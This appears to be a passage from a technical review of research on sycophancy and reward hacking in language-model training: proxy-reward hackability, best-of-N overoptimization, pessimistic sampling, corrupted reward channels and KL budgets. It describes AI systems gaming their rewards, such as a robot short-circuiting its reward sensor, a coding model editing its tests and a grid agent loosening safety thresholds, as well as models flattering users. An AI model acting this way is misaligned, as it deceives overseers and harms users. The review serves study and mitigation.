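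Later models score better on developers' tests. Wizwand's benchmark listing *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 14.5, the main GPT-5 model 5.2 and its reasoning version 4. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's safety and behaviour, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but notes a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A model can lower its sycophancy score by disagreeing more with everyone, so it is useful to measure both.

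These scores show that sycophancy can be reduced, but not whether better data or better algorithms reduced it. Yao and colleagues' results also suggest caution about tests that count how often a model changes its answer. A model may pass because it has become less willing to change any answer, including a wrong one. Testing it with users who correctly point out an error would reveal this.

### When nobody can check the answer

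For questions with checkable answers, developers can supply the information that biased comparisons lack. An answer key shows which beliefs are false, as the agreement penalty requires, and a program can reward correct answers directly. Shapira and colleagues argue that if such a reward still favours agreement with errors, someone specified the check wrongly. Developers can therefore solve sycophancy about arithmetic or the muscle question with existing knowledge, although applying it to every such question may be expensive.

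Sycophancy is a harder problem when raters cannot judge the answer, for example on a disputed medical question or a long technical argument. As the previous section explained, even a small preference for agreement can then decide most of their choices.

Swapping the user's position can still reveal sycophancy in these cases. Yao and colleagues describe ELEPHANT, a 2025 benchmark in which Cheng and coauthors presented 11 models with moral conflicts from either side. The models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases. A model that tells both people they were right is following the user, regardless of who was right. Training against this inconsistency could remove the dependence on the user's position, but it would not show which side deserved support, so a model could become consistent by always supporting the wrong side.

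The swap is least useful for personal advice. Someone who values security and someone who values adventure may deserve different answers about whether to leave a job, and each may prefer the answer that fits what they already think. If the better answer changes with the user, the calculation can no longer separate quality from agreement, because either could change raters' choices. Separating them requires evidence beyond the choices raters make straight after reading the answers. It might help to know how the decision turned out, or what the person thinks of the advice a year later.

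## Reward hacking and the choice of optimization method

A trained reward model's scores reflect its raters' mistakes. Developers still have to choose how to optimize against the model, and some methods do far more damage than others with the same proxy reward. To find out how much reward hacking a better method could prevent, we can hold the proxy reward fixed and ask what any optimizer could achieve with it.

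### Proxies that are safe to optimize

With an ideal proxy, raising the proxy reward would never lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A pair doesn't count if the two policies tie under either reward.

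Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where each clean room has a true value of one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it ignores the kitchen, it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together. A small change in the rooms' true values can also make a proxy hackable. If the kitchen is worth 2 points and the other rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, a proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

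The safe cases are no longer safe once the robot can randomize its actions. The first proxy, for example, counts only the attic and the bedroom. One policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else. Another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.5 versus 0.4) but lower on the true reward (0.5 versus 1.4).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the available policies include every small variation on at least one of them, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums both vary across policies but rank them differently, some small change to a policy raises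 one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still include every small variation on some policy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list of policies always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a perfect copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition that the original proof used but did not state, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Visit counts measure how often each policy takes each action in each state. Suppose the robot can only clean the attic on zero, one or two days a week. The visit counts of these three policies lie on one line, so any reward for cleaning ranks the policies in that order, in the reverse order, or all equal. A proxy that isn't constant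 therefore either matches the true ranking or reverses it. The correction matters little in practice, because most lists of policies meet the condition, and it does not affect the theorem about small variations.

### Why a hackable proxy may do no harm

A proxy can be hackable even if optimizing it never causes harm. The randomizing robot's proxy is hackable, but a robot that maximizes it will always clean the attic and the bedroom, which earns a true reward of at least two points. Skalse and colleagues stress that their definition counts any policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, even one that optimization would never find, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. They cite experiments by Pan and coauthors, who built proxy rewards for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five.

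*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the base policy. By this standard, the robot's proxy is not hackable if the base policy cleans fewer than two rooms on average.

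In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that reward hacking is still inevitable because any evaluation measures fewer aspects of quality than people care about. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among all the aspects. Suppose there are two equally valuable aspects, quality is the square root of effort, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to what people want. If the evaluation measures only the first aspect, the agent puts 80% of its effort there, although an even split would be best. This conclusion depends on the proof's assumption that unmeasured aspects add nothing to the reward, which does not follow from evaluation being finite. A single score equal to the total value of the work would also satisfy the axiom of finite evaluation, since it compresses many aspects into one number, but an agent that maximized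 it would divide its effort optimally. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that one score controls only one direction in the space of qualities, but if people value that direction, no other needs controlling. They also accept that the distortion shrinks when work on measured aspects improves unmeasured ones. Their result applies to evaluations that leave out something people value, which is a common fault but not one that every finite evaluation must have.

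The size of the disagreement matters too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proposes ignoring small reversals when an agent plans with an imperfect model of its environment, and the same reasoning works for rewards. If every policy's proxy value is within 0.1 of its true value, maximizing the proxy loses at most 0.2 of true reward, even if the proxy is hackable. Reward models have no such guarantee. At best they are accurate on average over the base policy's answers, and they can be badly wrong about a rare one.

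### The loss that no algorithm can avoid

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out what this kind of average accuracy can guarantee. For a single prompt, an algorithm may draw any number of answers from the base policy and see each one's probability and reward-model score. It must then return one answer. Its regret is how far its average true reward falls short of a good policy's.

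The minimum regret depends on two numbers. One is the reward model's mean squared error, the average of (score − true reward)² over the base policy's answers. The other measures coverage, which is how much probability the base policy already gives to the answers a good policy would choose:

coverage coefficient = average, over the good policy's answers, of (probability under the good policy / probability under the base policy)

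A larger coverage coefficient means worse coverage. It equals 1 when the two policies are identical. If the good policy always gives one particular answer, the coefficient is 25 when the base policy gives that answer 4% of the time, and 1,000 when it does so 0.1% of the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that for every base policy and every algorithm there is a case, consistent with these two numbers, in which

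regret ≥ ¼ × √(coverage coefficient × mean squared error)

The theorem requires a coefficient of at least 16. With a coefficient of 25 and a squared error of 0.01, the product is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, so the regret is at least 0.125. If rewards run from 0 to 1, every algorithm can lose an eighth of the range.

A simple case shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the base policy has 25 equally likely answers and the reward model gives them all the same score, though one is actually better by 0.5. The squared error on that answer is 0.25, but the base policy gives it only 4% of the time, so the mean squared error is 0.01. The scores are the same whichever answer is better, so they can't help an algorithm find it. Any algorithm returns at least one of the 25 answers no more than 4% of the time, and if that answer is the better one, the algorithm's regret is at least 0.48. The theorem's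 figure is lower because it must hold for every base policy.

A more accurate reward model or a better base policy lowers the bound. Drawing more answers doesn't, because the bound does not depend on the number of draws.

| Situation | Coverage coefficient | Mean squared error | Minimum regret in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 25 | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| The base policy gives the good answer 6.25% of the time instead of 4% | 16 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
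| The reward model's typical error halves | 25 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| Both improvements | 16 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| The base policy gives the good answer only 1% of the time | 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

This counts as missing information, but only relative to a particular reward model and base policy. New comparisons could make the reward model more accurate, and training the base policy on good answers could improve its coverage.

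### Why best-of-N gets worse as N grows

Standard methods often lose more than the bound requires. Suppose about 96% of the base policy's answers are ordinary, with a true reward of 0.5, and 4% are good, with a true reward of 0.9. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. One answer in 10,000 is worthless, but a flaw in the reward model gives it a score of 1. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, but best-of-N returns a worthless answer whenever one appears among the N samples.

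| N | Chance of returning the worthless answer | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

This is overoptimization, which the proxy reward does not reveal. The first hundred samples help because good answers start to appear. After that, more samples mainly turn up the rare answers that the reward model gets wrong.

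Huang and colleagues prove that the same two effects govern best-of-N in general. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming N is large enough for good answers to turn up, its regret is at most

coverage coefficient / N + √(N × mean squared error)

The second term grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was under the base policy, which magnifies any error on that answer. A developer has to raise N to get more good answers, but this also exposes the reward model's worst mistakes. When coverage is good, the unavoidable regret is proportional to the reward model's typical error, the square root of its mean squared error. But for every choice of N, there is a case where best-of-N's regret is proportional to that error raised to the power two-thirds. With a typical error of 0.001, these figures are 0.001 and 0.01, so best-of-N can have about ten times the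 unavoidable regret. The best N may also differ from prompt to prompt, and developers usually can't tell when they have passed it.

### A pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues propose a replacement called InferenceTimePessimism, which allows for the possibility that a high score is a mistake. It aims for the policy that maximizes

average score − β × χ² divergence from the base policy

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is (C − 1)/2, where C is the new policy's coverage coefficient. It is a natural penalty because C also limits the reward model's average error on the new policy's answers, which is at most the square root of the product of C and the mean squared error. A policy that moves towards answers the base policy rarely gives must therefore score high enough to justify the risk.

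The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's base probability by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below the cutoff λ. The algorithm draws answers from approximately this policy without further training.

1. Draw N answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the amount by which scores exceed λ, counting lower scores as zero, averages β over the sample.
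3. Draw new answers one at a time. Reject those that score below λ, and accept the others with a probability proportional to their lead over λ, which reaches 100% for the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If the algorithm accepts none of N answers, return one more draw from the base policy.

In the example with the worthless answer, setting β to 0.002 puts the cutoff at about 0.85, so the algorithm rejects all ordinary answers. It always accepts the worthless answer and accepts good answers 33% of the time. But the base policy gives good answers 400 times as often, so the worthless one makes up 0.75% of what users see. The average true reward is 0.89, and the algorithm takes about 75 draws on average to accept an answer. A limit of 100,000 draws would give the same result as a limit of 1,000.

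The KL penalty is more sensitive to high scores because it multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/β). In this example, it works well when β is 0.05, giving an average true reward of 0.88. When β is 0.01, the worthless answer's 0.1 higher score multiplies its odds relative to a good answer by about 22,000, and users see it 98% of the time. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that in some problems no value of β lets the KL penalty match the best achievable guarantee.

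With a suitable β and enough samples, InferenceTimePessimism matches it up to a constant factor. For any fixed β, its guarantee stays the same as N grows further. But developers still have to tune β, because its ideal value depends on the coverage coefficient and the reward model's error, which they don't know.

#### What the experiments compared

Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions of a general knowledge test (MMLU). They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and drew repeated samples from them. As N grew, best-of-N's accuracy on GSM8K with the smallest reward model rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method's accuracy kept rising. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K when Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, was the base policy.

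| Size of reward model | Pessimistic method | Best of 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 billion parameters | +0.9% | −5.6% |
| 2 billion | +5.6% | +4.1% |
| 3 billion | +12.0% | +12.1% |
| 7 billion | +12.4% | +13.1% |

Across the three tests and four reward models, the pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The experimental setup also favoured this method, because the researchers used the best β for each task but kept N at 8,192. The results are good evidence that pessimism protects against an N that is far too large, but weak evidence that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

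Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences were small because of the tasks they chose. Each answer was either right or wrong, and the best policy spreads its probability evenly over the right ones. Their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case. They expect larger differences when quality varies more finely, for example if graders also judged the reasoning, but they leave that experiment to future work.

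### Average reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N more favourably. They interpret the experiments in the earlier paper, which Block also co-wrote, as showing that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the pessimistic method, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed.

Sriraman and Block instead measure success by win rate, the chance that the returned answer is better than a fresh answer from the base policy, with ties counting as half. They also change the measure of the reward model's error to pairwise error, which is how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two answers from the base policy is better. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

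An extreme example shows why the conclusion changes. Suppose 0.1% of the base policy's answers are brilliant, with a true reward of 100. Another 5% are good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. The reward model gives both brilliant and good answers a score of 1. With a large N, best-of-N returns a brilliant answer about 2% of the time and a good one otherwise.

| Measure | Best-of-N | Always giving a brilliant answer |
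| --- | --- | --- |
| Average true reward | 3 | 100 |
| Win rate against the base policy | 97% | nearly 100% |

The reward model's mean squared error is almost 10, which is very large when most answers are worth 0 or 1. Its pairwise error is only 0.00005, because a random pair seldom contains one brilliant answer and one good one. According to Sriraman and Block, the proof that best-of-N is suboptimal relies on rare answers with very large rewards. Such answers hardly affect the win rate, so best-of-N's disadvantage disappears when performance is measured that way.

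They also object that squared error depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten changes neither the answers that best-of-N returns nor the pairwise error, but it can make the squared error much larger. A low pairwise error still does not guarantee a high average reward.

Some loss remains unavoidable under the new measures. Sriraman and Block prove a lower bound that again combines the reward model's error with the base policy's coverage. Best-of-N still gets worse when N is too large. In the earlier example, its win rate at N = 10,000 is 36%, because it returns the worthless answer 63% of the time.

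Sriraman and Block's remedy is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism. It draws N answers, keeps the fraction 1/M with the highest scores, and returns one of those at random. In that example, with N at 10,000 and M at 25, it keeps 400 answers. On average one of them is the worthless answer, so users see it about 0.25% of the time, and raising N further doesn't change this. Developers have to tune M instead of N, so Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where nobody needs to raise N freely. They also prove that the χ² method's shortfall in win rate can be arbitrarily many times larger than their own method's.

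Both verdicts are correct for the goals they assume, so the choice between them depends on whether the size of a mistake matters. Suppose a coding assistant writes slightly better code than the base policy 99 times out of 100 and deletes the user's files the other time. Its win rate is 99%, but few people would want to use it. For safety, average reward is the better goal. Sriraman and Block would reply that a numerical reward is somewhat artificial when people only give comparisons. The earlier results on comparisons partly support them, since choices reveal how much better one answer is only if people's errors follow a known pattern. Developers who want to limit rare disasters must either assume such a pattern or collect other data, such as estimates of how much harm each mistake would do.

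### When the reward signal itself is corrupted

All the guarantees above assume that the reward model is accurate on average over the base policy's answers. But an agent that explores may reach situations where the reward signal breaks down completely. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They call a state corrupt if the observed reward there differs from the true one.

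If any state could be corrupt in any way, the two-worlds argument shows that no agent, even one designed to allow for corruption, can do well in every case. Each possible world can be paired with a second one in which each state's true reward is one minus its true reward in the first, so 0.8 becomes 0.2, and corruption in the second world makes the observed rewards the same in both. Any agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to one point per step. Its two regrets then add up to the gap between the best and the worst policy, so in at least one world its regret is at least half that gap.

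Corrupt rewards can do great harm even when they are rare. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment where the agent can move freely, high rewards are common and at most two states are corrupt. With 100 states that might be corrupt, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 point per step in the long run. A Bayesian agent that uses the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can lose just as much. Each agent settles on the single state that looks best, and in some possible world that state is corrupt.

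#### Choosing at random among good options

An agent can limit this damage without new data by optimizing less hard. Everitt and colleagues adapt quantilization, in which the agent visits every state and then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold. Suppose at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.97, and about 3% of states pass it. Then at most about 3% of those that pass are corrupt, and the average loss is at most about 0.06 points per step. Sriraman and Block's rule for choosing among the highest-scoring answers works similarly.

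The agent still can't identify which states are corrupt. It does well only on the assumption that good states far outnumber corrupt ones. If the shower were one of only two places with a high reward, the agent would end up there half the time.

#### Feedback from outside the state

Quantilization only limits this problem, but different data can solve it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing in the data can contradict the high reward it sees in the shower. Everitt and colleagues study what they call decoupled feedback, where the agent can also learn about a state while it is in a different one, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

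Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt.

| Feedback | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | Possible true rewards of states 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About the current state only | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
| About both states | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |

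With ordinary feedback, either observation could be false, so three possibilities remain, and revisiting the same states would not eliminate any of them. With decoupled feedback, the shared answer could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, which the agent can rule out.

If the two observations had conflicted, the agent couldn't have told which one was correct. The general theorem therefore has a stricter condition. Let q be the largest number of states that could be corrupt. The agent can learn every state's true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With one corrupt state, observations from three different states are enough, because at least two of them are correct and the agent can take the majority.

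Some sources of feedback meet these conditions more easily than others. A careful human evaluation in the laboratory can serve as an observation from a safe state. Stories about how people should behave can describe almost any situation, and the agent can receive them almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less reliable, because it mostly reveals the value of states the person could soon reach. Everitt and colleagues construct a case where the only evidence about what the person wants comes from a corrupt state, and an agent that learns by watching draws the wrong conclusion.

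When a coding model can edit the tests that score it, developers can get feedback that the model hasn't corrupted by running a second copy of the tests that it cannot reach. This catches deleted tests, but not faulty code that passes because the original tests were incomplete.

Decoupled feedback works only if the errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the feedback. This is plausible for a broken sensor, which has no effect on what people say in the kitchen. But if all the sources could be wrong in the same way, as when raters share a preference for agreeable answers, the impossibility result applies again.

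## Reward hacking and the amount of preference data

When the reward model is fixed, a better optimization method prevents some reward hacking but not all of it. Developers can also collect more comparisons and train a better reward model, so they need to know how much harder they can safely optimize against it. Later work builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimized a language model against each proxy.

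The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N it followed the formula

true reward = d × (α − β × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy

For example, with α at 1 and β at 0.2, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 and returns to its starting value when the divergence is 25. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the last d. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked higher and at a larger divergence.

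Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher score. This suggests that the proxies were limited by the amount of data rather than the amount of training.

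### A ceiling set by the data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the missing rule. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Developers choose M pairs of answers in advance, without knowing their rewards, and collect one comparison for each. The KL budget is K, measured with natural logarithms in units called nats. The base policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns the average. Every algorithm's gain over the base policy then satisfies

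gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain once by the KL budget and once by the data.

1. For any quantity f, its average under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the base policy. Let f be t times an answer's lead over the average reward, where t is any positive number. Because rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t makes this σ√(2K).
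2. M comparisons mention at most 2M answers, of which 2pM suit the prompt on average. The data say nothing about any other answer, so its expected reward is just the average. No algorithm can therefore do better than to find the best suitable answer that the comparisons mention. A calculation like the one in step 1 shows that this answer's expected lead is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).
3. Both limits always hold, so the smaller one applies.

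The limit in step 2 would hold even if the comparisons revealed the exact reward of every answer they include. The missing information is about the answers that nobody compared, so more careful raters can't raise this limit. More comparisons can raise it, but slowly. The table assumes a KL budget large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Ceiling if every answer suits the prompt (p = 1) | Ceiling if 1% do (p = 0.01) |
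| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 2.5σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 4.5σ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.5σ | 5.8σ |

Doubling the ceiling of 3.9σ would take about eight trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get reasonably close to the ceiling. With a million comparisons, developers can compare every pair among 1,414 answers, which ranks them completely if the labels contain no errors. When p is 1, the best of these answers is on average about 3.3σ above the mean. Using earlier labels to choose the next pairs could do better. A knockout tournament with a million comparisons finds the best of about a million answers, which is roughly 4.9σ above the mean, but the theorem doesn't cover it because each round depends on earlier results. It can therefore matter which answers developers label, as well as how many. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses a worst-case analysis over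 a class of possible rewards to derive a rule for choosing them, whereas earlier methods choose them by the model's uncertainty.

### Setting the KL budget

A KL budget K above log(1 + 2pM) can't raise the ceiling further, and a much smaller one wastes data. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that K grow in step with log(pM), so each doubling of the data allows another 0.69 nats of divergence. For best-of-N, the divergence is roughly log N − 1, so N can double each time the data double.

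The rule gives only a rough guide. With a million comparisons and p = 1, the ceiling stops rising at 14.5 nats, but the scheme that ranks 1,414 answers can use only about 7.3 nats. In best-of-N sampling, those limits correspond to N = 5.4 million and N = 3,800, so a developer would still have to find the right budget by experiment.

The derivation does not imply that the true reward falls once the information in the comparisons is used up. Suppose the proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons. The average proxy reward then equals the average true reward for every policy that relies on those comparisons, so extra optimization neither raises nor lowers the true reward. In this model, missing information limits how high the true reward can go, and more comparisons can raise that limit. Any decline after the peak comes from a proxy that uses the available information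 poorly, which a better way of training the proxy could prevent.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 300 comparisons per prompt and increased the total from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each dataset they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score.

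For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √log M line explained 97–99% for the larger proxies. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, this figure dropped to about 95–96% for the two smaller proxies.

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't always distinguish √log M from log M. For the 0.6-billion proxy, the difference in fit was never statistically significant, and log M fitted slightly better when labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted better when labels were error-free. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because √log M is almost linear in log M over this range, deviating by at most about 4% of the total rise. The choice would matter little in practice,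 since both predict a modest gain from each tenfold increase in data.

The good fit doesn't confirm the theory behind the formula. The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparisons give no information about an answer that nobody compared. But every prompt and answer in the test was new, so the proxies could score them only by generalizing from other answers. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how far the data carry over to other prompts, but in the proof, the data still give information only about answers that someone compared.

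The ceiling can disappear if rewards have more structure. Suppose the true reward depends only on how many of the user's questions an answer addresses, and the learner knows this but doesn't know whether addressing more is better. It could find out from one error-free comparison, and then only the KL budget would limit the gain. Real preferences presumably lie between this case and complete independence, so the ceiling doesn't apply to reward learning in general.

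The experiment also used a model in place of people. Gao and colleagues point out that this setup doesn't capture any gap between the labels and what people want. If raters favour answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on more comparisons learns that preference more accurately, and the formula describes progress towards satisfying it rather than towards what people want.

Aouad and colleagues chose among answers that the language model had already produced, or reweighted them to imitate training with a KL penalty, without training the model itself. Reinforcement learning may need a different budget, because Gao and colleagues found that it used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. They also found that a stronger KL penalty worked like stopping training earlier and didn't raise the true reward at a given divergence.

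### When a KL budget protects against errors

A KL budget is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether this works depends on how common very large errors are. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the chance of a larger error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

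Suppose a policy gives a total probability of 1/t to answers whose error exceeds a threshold t, and leaves the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. This raises the average proxy reward by about a point or more. The table compares the resulting KL divergence for a heavy-tailed error, which exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a light-tailed one, which exceeds t with probability exp(−t).

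| Threshold t | How often the policy gives such answers | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward within any KL limit, however small, by behaving almost exactly like the base policy and very occasionally giving an answer that the reward model wildly overrates. Its true reward stays about the same as the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for every heavy-tailed proxy reward, but note that training might not find them.

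Light-tailed errors are safer. If the true reward and the error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy for the proxy with a KL budget of K raises both by √K, so a larger budget always increases the true reward. Kwa and colleagues state a similar result for all light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward, but it fails for the exponential error in the table, so it needs a stronger condition. With that error and a budget of 8 nats, the best policy for the proxy raises the error by about 10 points and the true reward by 0.9, and no budget can raise the true reward by more than 1.

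A KL budget can also fail when the proxy's errors depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality but makes large errors on mediocre answers and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers that the proxy overrates. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence of this kind explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, because they found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They also searched for inputs that Starling 7B-alpha, the larger of the two, would overrate. Producing the best one they found 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average proxy reward by only about 0.02.

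Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the proxy reward, though this may hide differences that matter. For example, a trading system would receive the same reward for every loss beyond the cap, however large. Developers could instead replace the KL budget with a limit on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL does. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this limit keeps the average proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. One version uses the χ² penalty from the previous section. When they artificially stretched the proxy's extreme scores in experiments, the gold score rose more steadily with the proxy reward under the stricter penalties than under KL. Their theorem limits only the proxy reward, so it doesn't guarantee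 that the true reward improves.

Even when errors are light-tailed, a KL budget limits the average change in behaviour but not the worst answer. Suppose the base policy does something disastrous once in 10,000 answers. A policy that does it once in 100 can have a KL divergence of only 0.04 nats from the base policy, far below the budgets discussed above. If the reward model overrates that answer, the KL budget will not prevent the harm.

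### How much must an objective specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent with no KL budget. Its designers choose a proxy reward for outcomes before they know which ones the agent will be able to bring about. The agent then learns how its environment works and maximizes the proxy. In one example, a coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and risks a catastrophic blackout.

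Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain. In a simplified case where every outcome is either safe or unsafe,

bits needed ≥ (1 / chance that a given outcome is attainable) × D

Here D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins. The first lands heads with the probability of safety that the designers require of the agent, and the second with the probability that an arbitrary outcome is safe. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the agent must be safe at least half the time, D is about 4 bits. If each outcome also has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, which means at least 4 million comparisons if comparisons are the only source. If that chance is one in a billion, both minimums rise to 4 billion.

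The number is so large because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If there are a million groups of outcomes and only one will turn out to be attainable, the proxy must still rank a safe outcome at the top of every group, which takes about 4 bits per group.

This proof also assumes that outcomes have independent rewards, so learning one outcome's reward reveals nothing about another's. Marklund and colleagues extend it to broad categories whose members all have the same reward, and argue that the requirement stays just as large if each category has only a tiny chance of being attainable. That assumption is the weak point, because the bound falls to a few bits if one category is "leave the grid as it is" and the agent can almost always achieve it. The theorem is a strong argument against rewards that score each outcome separately, but a weaker one against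 rewards that capture general rules.

Aouad and colleagues start from a similar model but find only a plateau. In their model, an answer that nobody compared is as good as the base policy's average, so optimizing without information does no harm. In Marklund and colleagues' model, an arbitrary outcome is much worse than the outcome an agent would bring about if it knew nothing about its environment, so a capable agent with a poor proxy does worse than one that acts at random. Which model fits better depends on how far optimization can take the system from ordinary behaviour.

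Limiting optimization can restore safety. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive amount of information, some proxy, optimized at some strength, beats the best uninformed policy, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". The law doesn't give developers a way to find that strength or to determine whether their own proxy is suitable.

The lower bound also doesn't apply if designers can update the objective after the agent starts to act, because they then need information only about situations that arise. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for language models by splitting a distance d from the base policy into k rounds, with fresh comparisons and a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same in every round, the final true reward is β × d × log k higher than with a single round. Gao and colleagues didn't test this estimate.

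### Training-set size across 1,601 methods

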